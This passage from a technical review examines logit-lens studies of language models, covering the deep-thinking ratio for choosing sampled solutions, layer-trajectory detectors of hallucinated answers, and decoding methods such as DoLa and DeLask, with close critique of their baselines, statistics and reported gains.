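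The ratio doesn't work as a general measure of effort. When Chen and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning level, accuracy improved but the ratio fell. They suggest that at higher levels, the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision. They also caution against comparing ratios between models.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

Sorting solutions pooled from different questions may partly separate easy questions from hard ones, because easy questions could produce solutions with high ratios. Comparing only solutions to the same question avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 solutions per question, kept the 24 with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. To save computation, they calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens and stopped generating the other 24 solutions at that point. For comparison, they selected half the solutions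 by self-certainty in the same way.

| Model | Benchmark | Vote of all 48 | Half chosen by self-certainty | Half chosen by deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| | AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
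| | AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Selecting solutions by the ratio matched or beat the full vote every time, with about half the computation. It also beat self-certainty on seven of the eight rows. These results are better evidence for the ratio than the correlations are. Length doesn't explain them, because the reported computation figures imply that the selected solutions' average length was within about 2% of the average for all 48.

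But the gains are small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so an increase of 3.3 points is one more correct answer. The gain for gpt-oss-120B on AIME 2025 is also uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists the full vote at 90.0% instead of 92.7%. Chen and colleagues chose the 50-token prefix because it did best on AIME 2025, one of the benchmarks in the main comparison. Prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens scored 92.0% to 92.7% on that benchmark.

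The comparison also lacks a vote over 24 randomly chosen solutions, which would use about the same amount of compute and might be only slightly less accurate than a vote over 48. Self-certainty is a partial control because a poor selection rule can do worse than random selection.

Fifty tokens are enough, which is surprising because the ratio is noisy over so few. In one AIME example, a correct solution had a ratio of 19.0% and a wrong one 13.9%, a difference that would amount to two or three tokens out of 50. The opening of a solution may show whether the model has chosen a good approach, but Chen and colleagues don't test this.

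### Late settling in good solutions and in wrong answers

On multiple-choice questions answered with a single token, wrong answers tend to settle slightly later than correct ones. Chen and colleagues, however, found that late settling was more common in correct solutions. The two results concern different quantities, so they need not conflict.

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a solution's tokens that settle late. About 700 of the 3,725 tokens in the correct AIME solution settled late, compared with about 3,850 of the 27,724 in the wrong one. The wrong solution had a lower ratio but more than five times as many late-settling tokens.

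Late-settling tokens could therefore be more likely than other tokens to contain a mistake, even though solutions from the same model with a higher share of them are better. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 late-settling tokens contains a mistake, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. The correct solution would then have about 1 expected mistake and the wrong one about 6.

The tasks also differ. When the answer is a single token, the model has one pass through its layers to produce it, and late settling may mean that it lacks the necessary knowledge. In a written solution, the late-settling tokens may include the results of calculations, so a higher ratio could mean more new work and less repetition. In Chen and colleagues' plotted example, the answer "13" settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. A solution that repeats the same steps would therefore tend to have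 a lower ratio. Hu suggests using settling depth, along with the variety of tokens in the output, to detect when a model starts repeating itself.

The multiple-choice result compares individual questions, while Chen and colleagues' correlations compare groups of solutions. A relationship between groups may not hold for individual tokens.

Internal consistency is closer to the single-token case because it uses only the answer token. Xie and colleagues found that the layers agreed less when that token was wrong, even when the model had written out a solution first, which fits the multiple-choice result. A more direct test would compare correct and wrong solutions of similar length to the same question, measuring both the answer token's settling depth and the whole solution's ratio.

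### Late-settling tokens and informative tokens

If late-settling tokens are the important ones in a solution, they should also carry information about the answer. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) tested this in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* by comparing these tokens with mutual information peaks, which Qian, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A peak is a token whose final hidden state has unusually high mutual information with the correct answer, compared with other tokens in the same solution.

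Yauw and colleagues tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen and one on Llama, on 200 problems each in mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the depth cutoff of 0.85 but changed the definition of settling to require that the divergence stay below the threshold through the last layer. They also applied the model's final normalisation before decoding, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' formula.

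In the ten combinations of model and subject with enough peaks to analyse, 63–94% of the peaks were late-settling tokens, averaging 82%. Yauw and colleagues conclude that informative tokens also take a lot of computation.

This result is less impressive given that 46–76% of all tokens settled late, according to their appendix. If the rate for a given task were 76%, randomly chosen tokens would settle late nearly as often as the average peak. For the Llama model, 72% of peaks settled late in logic and 78% in common sense, both above the 47–67% for tokens in general. In programming, 63% of its peaks settled late, which may be no higher than the rate for randomly chosen tokens.

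Although peaks tend to settle late, very few late-settling tokens are peaks, because peaks make up only 1–3% of all tokens. The most common peaks were words such as "So", "Wait" and "First", while the most common late-settling tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words. The two groups shared fewer than half of their 20 most frequent tokens.

Punctuation and function words often settled early in Chen and colleagues' example, so it seems odd to find them among late-settling tokens. They may appear there because they are so common. If they make up 60% of a text and 40% of them settle late, the late-settling ones make up 24% of all tokens. If 55% of the remaining words settle late, those make up only 22%. The stricter settling rule and the choice of models may also matter. Whatever the reason, a high ratio doesn't mean that most late-settling tokens are calculations.

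The peaks are not very stable. Three sampled solutions to the same maths problem shared 9–28% of their peak tokens on average, depending on the model. For the smaller Qwen model, the method found no peaks in logic, and the share of maths problems with a peak varied from 52% to 94% depending on one setting of the statistical estimate.

Yauw and colleagues did not test whether the deep-thinking ratio predicts correct solutions, and no independent group appears to have repeated that part of Chen and colleagues' work. In *GDTR*, Cho, Kang and colleagues applied a version of settling depth to Evo 2 7B, a model of DNA sequences. The model's predictions settled about two layers earlier at splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin the copied genetic message, than in other regions. This result isn't evidence about reasoning in language models.

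### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models carry out intermediate steps without writing them down. A version of CODI based on Llama 3.2 1B reasons through a series of hidden vectors before it answers. A lens can decode these vectors into candidate tokens, which can be tracked across reasoning steps as well as layers.

In small exploratory experiments described in a forum post, the final answer appeared among the leading candidates most often at the second and fourth of six steps, at every list length from one to ten. "Therefore" entered the leading candidates only after the third step and became more common through the sixth. The author suggests that the model settles on an answer at step three and signals this at step five. Earlier work found that replacing the last two vectors with random ones did not reduce accuracy, which would fit a model that had already finished its calculation.

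Other results from the same experiments complicate this account. A linear classifier trained to distinguish final answers from intermediate numbers responded most strongly at steps three and five, not at two and four. Its training data had about four intermediate numbers for every final answer. A tuned lens trained only on step five also returned "Therefore" at steps one and three, which the author thinks may be due to overfitting. Tuned lenses trained on CODI's hidden vectors did not work on states from outside CODI, so the choice of training data can change which candidates appear and when.

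## Predicting errors from candidate trajectories

Average trajectories can differ between right and wrong answers but still be of little use for catching errors. A useful detector has to work on answers that weren't used to build it and predict errors better than final-layer confidence, which every forward pass already produces. Researchers usually test their detectors on new examples but seldom compare them with a strong measure of confidence.

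Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC can be interpreted without knowing how common errors were in the test data.

### Rank, probability and entropy at every layer

Liu and colleagues tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the logit lens to compute seven numbers per layer: the entropy, the output token's rank and cross-entropy, and whether that token belonged to the top-p group for each of four values of p. A 32-layer model yields 224 numbers for one output token. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct.

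They trained on 80% of 6,557 TriviaQA questions and tested on the rest. For MMLU, they trained on 14,042 questions and tested on 1,531. For comparison, they had each model answer and then output a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of both methods.

| Model | TriviaQA: lens features | TriviaQA: stated confidence | MMLU: lens features | MMLU: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
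| Llama-3-8B | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.590 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.847 | 0.512 | 0.771 | 0.501 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.835 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.560 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.747 | 0.592 | 0.843 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | 0.736 | 0.939 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.812 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.629 |

The lens features did better in every case, but a number that the model writes down is a weak baseline. A more relevant test compared a classifier trained only on the final layer's features with one trained only on the other layers' features, and the second had a higher AUROC in all six models. This is the most direct evidence that trajectories contain information that final-layer confidence lacks.

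The comparison is uneven, though, because in a 32-layer model the classifier that uses every layer gets 217 numbers per token, while the one that uses only the final layer gets seven. Under greedy decoding, only two of those seven vary: entropy and cross-entropy. The other five are constant because the output token always ranks first at the final layer and always belongs to the top-p group. On TriviaQA, final-layer entropy and cross-entropy were also the every-layer classifier's most important features in all six models, and the last five or so layers generally mattered more than the rest.

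Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on single layers, and on TriviaQA some early layers did about as well as late ones. This is surprising because a lens extracts little about the next token from early layers. The early features may instead indicate the kind of question or the kind of word that begins the answer. If some kinds are harder than others, knowing the kind would be enough to predict many errors on similar questions, but a classifier that relies on this might not work on a new dataset.

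Another of their features predicts errors much better on some types of question than on others. The divergence between the lens's output before and after each multilayer perceptron had an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA, but a classifier trained on it scored only 0.537 to 0.555 on MMLU in the five models they measured.

### Entropy in three parts of each layer

*TriLens* trains a small neural network to detect wrong answers using only entropy, measured at three points in each layer. It tests this on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with four question-answering datasets, taking about 10,000 examples from each dataset. Half of the examples are correct and half are hallucinated, and the network trains on 80% of them.

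This table averages the reported AUROCs over the three models. SAPLMA is an established classifier that uses hidden states. Perplexity and output entropy measure final-layer confidence.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Output entropy | SAPLMA | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.564 | 0.707 | 0.772 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.570 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
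| TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.869 |

These are large gains over final-layer confidence. But perplexity and output entropy are single numbers that require no training, while TriLens is trained on about 8,000 labelled examples per dataset. A fairer comparison would train the same network on several final-layer measures.

The wrong answers may also differ from the right ones in ways that have little to do with truth. HaluEval supplies both the right and wrong answers, and the model processes them in a single forward pass instead of generating its own. If the supplied wrong answers were longer or more elaborate, a detector could learn to recognise their style. A classifier trained only on the answer text would show how much of the detector's performance is due to style.

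Candidate trajectories normally come from the residual stream, which is only one of the three points and accounts for only part of the performance. A simple linear classifier had an average AUROC of 0.814 with the residual stream's entropies alone, compared with 0.878 with all three sets. Using three copies of the residual entropies gave almost the same score as using one, so the improvement doesn't come from having more inputs. The most informative single layer for TriviaQA was near the end of the network, as in Liu and colleagues' results, but for some of the datasets that supply a passage to read, it was in the early or middle layers.

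TriLens also outperformed a network trained on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the last layer's. TriLens scored between 0.886 and 0.943 on the four datasets, while the other network scored between 0.762 and 0.893. Combining the two sets of features changed the average score by less than 0.001. How widely probability is spread at each layer therefore seems more informative than how far that layer's distribution is from the final one, although TriLens had three times as many inputs in this comparison.

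TriLens's strongest result is that it kept most of its advantage when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its average AUROC in that test was 0.848, while SAPLMA's was 0.678. Perplexity and output entropy need no training data, so their averages of 0.63 and 0.68 over all datasets and models are a reasonable comparison.

### Trajectories of "true" and "false"

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) avoided differences in word type by having models judge statements with a single word, "True" or "False". The 6,084 statements cover six domains, including cities and scientific facts.

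At each layer, they used the logit lens to track six words: true, yes, correct, false, no and incorrect. They averaged the logits of each word's variants, such as "True", "TRUE" and "true" with and without a leading space. Six numbers per layer make 192 for a 32-layer model, compared with 4,096 for a single hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. A neural network trained on five domains then judged statements from the sixth. The paper, which has not been through peer review, reports these accuracies:

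| Model | Model's own answers | Trajectory classifier | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The classifier predicts whether the statement is true, so it flags an error when its verdict differs from the model's. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the model's verdicts with the classifier's would cut the error rate from 10.0% to 9.3%, a net reduction of about one error in 14.

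The gain is much larger in the 1B model, but a simpler fix might produce some of the same gain. Lee and Yoshinaga found that affirmative words tend to rise earlier than negative ones whether or not the statement is true. If a weak model outputs "True" too readily, one could require a larger final gap between "True" and "False" before accepting a "True". The paper doesn't test a classifier with only the final layer's six numbers, which would have shown whether the earlier layers help.

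For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that used only the first 21 of 32 layers matched the model's own accuracy, which shows that much of the information is available early. But the number of layers used varies by model, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers chose it using separate data. Choosing it by test accuracy could account for gains of less than a percentage point.

When Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly, the gap between the two sides was also smaller, and the losing side's rank varied more across statements. If the gap is still small at the last layer, ordinary confidence scores would also reflect it.

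### Tokens that rise at the last moment

Kim and colleagues found only a weak link between late settling and wrong multiple-choice answers. In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) reports what looks like a much stronger link. Rathi ran Qwen3-0.6B on 2,500 sentences of news, scientific text, stories, tweets and code, and used the logit lens to track the rank of each correct next token. When that token rose sharply in rank only in the last quarter of the layers, the model's prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time.

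"Wrong" here means the prediction didn't match the next word in the text. If a model predicts "door" after "She opened the" and the story says "window", the prediction is wrong in this sense, but the model has made no factual error. Rathi's scoring is somewhat more lenient than exact matching because it also accepts synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. For words that WordNet doesn't cover, it accepts a prediction if the cosine similarity between its input embedding and that of the actual word is above 0.1883. Rathi set this threshold midway between the typical values for synonyms and antonyms, but antonyms were more similar than synonyms. The cosine test could therefore count "cold" as a correct prediction of "hot".

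The 86.1% is also less striking because the model was often wrong on other tokens too. Rathi doesn't give error rates for the other groups under the same scoring, but does report how often the correct token ranked first at any layer. The correct token never ranked first for 72% of late-rising tokens, 59% of those with flat or erratic trajectories, and 53% of those that rose smoothly and early. Under exact matching, the model must therefore have been wrong on at least 60% of all tokens.

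The reported mean final-layer probability was 0.035 for late-rising tokens and 0.166 for tokens that rose smoothly and early. This difference suggests that final-layer probability can distinguish the two groups, though Rathi argues that it cannot.

Rathi then combined three features into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − (α · monotonicity + β · entry speed + γ · persistence)

Monotonicity is the share of steps between layers at which the token's rank improves. Entry speed is the share of layers remaining when the token first enters the top 100, and persistence is the share of layers it spends in the top 10. Rathi used the full set of texts to fit the weights and did not report a separate test set. Persistence received most of the weight (0.861). On the 32,453 tokens outside the code samples, the AUROC was 0.8151, compared with 0.7783 for softmax probability.

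This comparison doesn't show that trajectories predict errors, because the score depends on the rank of the correct next token. Anyone who knows that token can check directly whether the model predicted it. Under exact matching, the token's rank at the last layer is 1 when the model is right and greater than 1 when it is wrong, so that rank alone would have an AUROC of 1.0.

The softmax baseline may also depend on the correct token, although Rathi describes softmax confidence as the probability of the model's top token. For predictions with a softmax probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.601 for the trajectory score. If the probabilities were spread evenly over that range, a perfectly calibrated confidence score would have an AUROC of only about 0.57, because an answer with 60% confidence isn't much more likely to be right than one with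 40%. The correct token's probability could have a much higher AUROC, because whenever it is above 0.5, the correct token must be the model's top token.

In *Closing the Verification Loop*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar late change that can be measured without knowing the right answer. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which writes detailed descriptions of audio clips. In their example, it described a female speaker as having a "male voice". The surprisal (cross-entropy) of the hallucinated words stayed high through the middle and late layers, then fell sharply in the last one or two. They report that surprisal declined smoothly for words faithful to the audio.

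They measure the bend in this curve over a set of late layers. If U_j is the token's surprisal at the j-th of these layers and ΔU_j = U_j − U_(j−1), then, apart from a small smoothing term:

curvature = Σ_j |ΔU_(j+1) − ΔU_j|

The invented examples below all have a final surprisal of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%, so final-layer confidence in the token is the same in each.

| Course of the surprisal | Values at five late layers | Curvature |
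|---|---|---|
| Smooth decline | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Collapse at the last layer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 |
| Collapse at the second of the five layers | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

Curvature distinguishes the first two cases, which final-layer confidence cannot do. But the formula detects an abrupt change without showing when it happened, so the third case has the same curvature as the second, even though the token settled much sooner.

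Ma and colleagues used curvature to give suspicious tokens less weight during training, but they don't report an AUROC for detecting errors. On a test of detailed audio descriptions, this weighting alone raised accuracy from 57.1% to 58.6%. The gain would be better evidence that curvature helps identify errors if assigning the same weights to tokens at random gave no benefit. Correct words can also emerge in late layers, as "mind" did after "never" in GPT-2 XL, so a late collapse alone isn't a reliable sign of hallucination.

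### Does more movement mean an error?

Detectors that use hidden states instead of candidate tokens disagree about whether movement between layers is a good sign. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, treat little movement as a warning. At each layer, they select the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the response and average their states. Drift is then the average distance between these averaged states at adjacent layers:

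drift = average over ℓ of ‖h̄_(ℓ+1) − h̄_ℓ‖

For Llama-3.1-8B on the maths problems in GSM8K, hallucinated responses had less drift, and drift detected them with an AUROC of 0.76. The full D²HScore also measures how widely the response's token states are spread within each layer. It beat the highest token probability, perplexity and output entropy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by margins of 0.001 to 0.28.

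The largest margins reflect very weak baselines. With Llama-2-7B on MMLU, all three confidence measures scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. If the researchers averaged confidence over every token of a response, the words around the answer may have obscured the model's confidence in the answer.

Response length could also affect drift. Longer responses have more selected tokens, and averaging more vectors cancels more of their individual variation. If that variation were independent, it would be half as large in an average of 100 vectors as in an average of 25. Longer responses would then show less drift. In Chen and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, longer solutions were also usually less accurate.

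In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) treat movement late in the network as the warning sign of error. They split models' descriptions of images into separate claims, then compared each claim's average state in the last four layers with its average state in the eight layers before those. A low cosine similarity between the two averages indicates more drift, which they hypothesize means a higher risk of error.

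The effect was tiny. For LLaVA-1.5 on everyday scenes, the average cosine was 0.8689 for true claims and 0.8674 for false ones. AUROC ranged from 0.488 to 0.576 over nine combinations of model and task, and the direction of the effect reversed in Llama-3.2-Vision. The average probability of the claim's tokens did better in seven of the nine combinations. Asking the model whether the claim was true, then reading the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", did best in all nine, with AUROCs from 0.677 to 0.819.

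The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because distance and cosine measure different kinds of movement. If a state goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), it moves a distance of 1 but its direction stays the same, so the cosine is 1. Correct answers could involve larger changes in length and smaller changes in direction than wrong answers. The studies also used different tasks and layers. Bhatia and colleagues' Contextual Alignment Score measures a third kind of drift, away from an intended meaning that someone has to specify. A detector's designer therefore can't assume that more drift means a higher risk of error, or a lower one.

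### What a list of tokens leaves out

Every candidate list is computed from a hidden state, so the state contains at least as much information as the list. A detector that uses the whole state should do better if it has enough training data and a suitable classifier. In Lee and Yoshinaga's tests, SAPLMA beat the trajectory classifier on five of six models, but by no more than two percentage points.

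Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their lens features had a higher AUROC than the best layer of hidden states in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their choice of classifier may explain part of this. Each split in a decision tree usually depends on one number, while the useful information in a hidden state may lie in a direction that combines thousands of them. The lens has already combined those numbers into logits.

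Discarding information can also make a detector more robust. A hidden state reflects the topic and wording of a question, which may predict errors in one dataset but not in another. That could be why SAPLMA did so much worse than TriLens when the test questions came from a different dataset. But a lens may miss evidence of an error in directions of the hidden state that barely affect the logits. Entropy discards even more information, including which tokens are competing.

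A compromise would be to train a classifier on the change in the state from each layer to the next. This keeps directions that the lens ignores and removes whatever stays constant across layers, such as a trace of the input word. Comparing all three kinds of input on the same answers, with a classifier suited to each, would show how much information a token list loses.

### What a fair comparison needs

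To measure what trajectories add, a researcher could train two classifiers of the same type on the same examples. One would use only final-layer measures for the answer's tokens, such as the top probability, its lead over the second and the entropy. The other would add the trajectory to these measures. The difference in their AUROC on new examples is the trajectory's contribution. Both classifiers could also use the probability the model gives "Yes" when it checks its own answer, which Atabuzzaman and colleagues' results suggest may be a much stronger baseline than a confidence score the model writes out.

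The test set must also be large enough to measure AUROC precisely. Liu and colleagues had about 1,300 test questions from TriviaQA. At that size, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.024. Detecting small gains would require a paired comparison, in which both classifiers score the same answers.

Matching token types matters because a detector can appear to predict errors when it only recognizes the type of token. In Rathi's data, the correct token never ranked first at any layer for 81.4% of verbs and 32.6% of determiners. If these were the final error rates in a text with equal numbers of each, a detector that could only tell verbs from determiners would have an AUROC of 0.75. Reporting results separately for names, numbers and function words would reveal whether a detector relies on such differences.

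New datasets are a harder test than new questions from the same dataset. TriLens and the classifier by Lee and Yoshinaga both did fairly well when the source or subject of the questions changed. Future tests should use answers that the model wrote itself, and should keep all wordings of a question together in either the training set or the test set.

Transfer to new models remains the largest gap. Liu and colleagues, TriLens, and Lee and Yoshinaga all train a separate classifier for each model. Reusing a classifier on another model isn't straightforward because the number of inputs can differ. TriLens, for example, produces 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. Resampling the trajectories to a common number of depths could fix this mismatch, but models also settle on a prediction at different depths.

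## Attempts to correct answers by acting on the drift

If late changes among the candidates cause wrong answers, altering those changes while the model runs should make its answers more accurate. Researchers have tried this without retraining the model, but they disagree about whether to strengthen or weaken the changes. The best-known method, DoLa, amplifies late changes on the theory that they show the model adding facts. Two newer methods weaken or undo some late changes on the theory that they are signs of error. Researchers report fewer errors with all three methods, which is a first reason to doubt that a gain in accuracy confirms the theory behind a method.

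### DoLa: amplifying what changes late

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) first used the logit lens on Meta's LLaMA-7B to measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's. The divergence was small from the middle layers on for function words and words copied from the question, but it stayed high in the last few layers for names and dates. They inferred that the late layers were adding factual knowledge.

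For each token, DoLa searches a preset range of layers for the one that differs most from the final layer L:

M = arg max over ℓ of JSD(p_ℓ, p_L)

It then scores each candidate by how much its probability has grown since layer M:

score(w) = log( p_L(w) / p_M(w) )

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. At an earlier layer M, Seattle has a probability of 0.5 and Olympia 0.05. At the final layer, Seattle still has 0.5 and Olympia 0.4. Greedy decoding would return Seattle. DoLa instead scores each token by the log of its final probability divided by its probability at layer M. Seattle scores log 1 = 0 and Olympia scores log 8 ≈ 2.1, so DoLa returns Olympia. A nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score even higher, so DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the leading token's final probability.

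The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised MC1, the share of questions on which the model scores the single correct answer highest, from 25.6% to 32.2%. It also raised MC2, the share of the total probability that goes to correct answers, from 40.6% to 63.8%. Generation took only 1–8% longer.

When the models wrote their own answers, part of the improvement with DoLa came from declining to comment less often. LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative, 38.1% of the time without DoLa and 8.2% with it. Its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder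 to hide, which the grader marked as false. LLaMA-7B rarely declined to comment even without DoLa, and its share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

The first of two controls by Chuang and colleagues contrasted the final layer with the input embedding alone. On MC2, this produced 88–94% of DoLa's gain in the four LLaMA models. This embedding depends only on the last token of the text, so the control uses no information about how the candidates changed between the first layer and the last. Most of the MC2 gain therefore doesn't depend on finding the layer where the prediction changed.

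The second control used FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage, and chose the early layer at random. In the three larger models, random choice did worse than ordinary decoding, while DoLa did better. But a single fixed layer, chosen on validation data, beat DoLa in seven of eight comparisons. The random version may have failed partly because switching layers from token to token made the scores it added up within an answer incomparable.

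### How DoLa's gains held up in other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a flaw in the original TruthfulQA scores. Researchers normally score a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. These are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it the same. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's raw scores without converting them into probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues report that these scores were all positive, so longer answers tended to get higher totals. On some TruthfulQA questions, the right answer is the longest.

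To show how much this matters, they built a version that does not contrast layers. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and summed the results. The table gives MC2 for six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, converted to probabilities | DoLa, raw scores | Constant added, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
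| Llama-2-7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 39.6% | 39.5% | 61.2% | 51.9% |

A constant with no information about earlier layers reproduced nearly all of the raw-score gain in five of the six models. With proper probabilities, DoLa still helped LLaMA-7B and Pythia but did almost nothing for the other four. It lowered Qwen2-72B's MC2 from 63% to 46%. The reported settings favor DoLa, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the ones with the highest MC1 they found for each model. On FACTOR, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 58% to 63%, lowered Pythia's from 51% to 48% and changed the others by no more than a point.

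The lens patterns explain why the contrast so often has no effect. DoLa ranks answer a above answer b if this difference is positive:

score(a) − score(b) = log( p_L(a) / p_L(b) ) − log( p_M(a) / p_M(b) )

Only the second term involves the early layer, and it is zero if that layer gives both answers the same probability, so an early layer that barely distinguishes the two answers can't correct the final layer's choice between them. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answer tokens both had low probabilities in the early layers, and that both probabilities then rose at the same layer. They note that this agrees with *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a study of multiple-choice questions. In OLMo, this pattern had appeared by 100 billion training tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the top token had a probability of nearly 1 in early layers.

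In a poster about DoLa, Chuang and colleagues cite follow-up papers in which the method helped vision-language models and models fine-tuned for factual accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues cite two papers in which it led to little or no improvement in fine-tuned models.

### Decoder layer skipping

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, from June 2026, takes the opposite approach to DoLa and weakens certain late changes. Its method, DeLask, decodes the later layers with the logit lens and computes how the probability vector changes at each one:

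Δ_ℓ = p_ℓ − p_(ℓ−1)

The driftance value is the cosine between two successive changes:

driftance_ℓ = cos(Δ_ℓ, Δ_(ℓ−1))

The measure is positive if a layer continues the previous layer's change and negative if the layer reverses that change. The idea comes from theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions, a transformer's layers act like steps of gradient descent, a procedure that gradually reduces an error. On this view, a reversal means the model has started to increase the error. But gradient descent also reverses direction when it corrects a step that went too far.

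Suppose the probabilities of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) at three consecutive layers. The changes are (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and the driftance is −0.87. DeLask would treat the third layer as a source of hallucination, although Canberra, the right answer, becomes the most probable there. Driftance, like overlap and cosine similarity, doesn't distinguish a correction from an error.

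DeLask acts when the driftance falls below a negative threshold, which was −0.15 in the best-performing version. It then blends the layer's output with its input:

new h_ℓ = α h_ℓ + (1 − α) h_(ℓ−1), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · driftance_ℓ))

Since h_ℓ is h_(ℓ−1) plus the layer's update, the blend equals h_(ℓ−1) plus α times that update. The formula is meant to weaken a layer more when the reversal is stronger. But at the best setting of β, 0.01, α is between 0.4975 and 0.4996 for every layer below the threshold, so DeLask cuts the update by about half however strong the reversal is.

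The method applies from about the middle of the network to just before the last layer. The table gives the reported scores for Llama-3-8B, including those from the paper's own test of DoLa.

| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | DeLask |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.72 | 38.43 | 41.74 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 57.10 | 56.38 | 58.76 |
| FACTOR, news | 67.47 | 65.12 | 68.56 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.77 | 54.47 | 58.71 |
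| MMLU | 65.25 | 61.36 | 65.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.33 | 50.34 | 54.10 |
| TriviaQA | 71.61 | 70.77 | 72.65 |
| GSM8K | 54.89 | 54.74 | 55.42 |
| CoQA | 67.40 | 62.91 | 68.05 |

DeLask raised all nine scores by 0.2 to 2.0 points, while DoLa lowered them all. In Llama-2-7B, DeLask raised eight of the nine scores by 0.3 to 2.1 points and lowered MMLU by 0.07. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than their size.

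The tests of β are a reason for caution about the method's 1.7-point gain on MC2. Changing β from 0.01 to 0.001 changes α by less than 0.003, so the two versions are nearly identical. Yet MC2 fell from 58.76 to 56.62, which is below the score for ordinary decoding, and this drop of 2.1 points is larger than the gain. The same tests list the MC1 score for ordinary decoding as 27.72 instead of 39.72, which may be a misprint.

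The starting layer matters too. Starting at layer 16 of 32 gave the best score on all five benchmarks in that comparison. Starting at layer 20 scored slightly below ordinary decoding on three of them, and starting at layer 4 cut GSM8K accuracy to 37.24%. The paper doesn't describe a separate validation set for these choices, so the gains may partly reflect picking the best of several settings.

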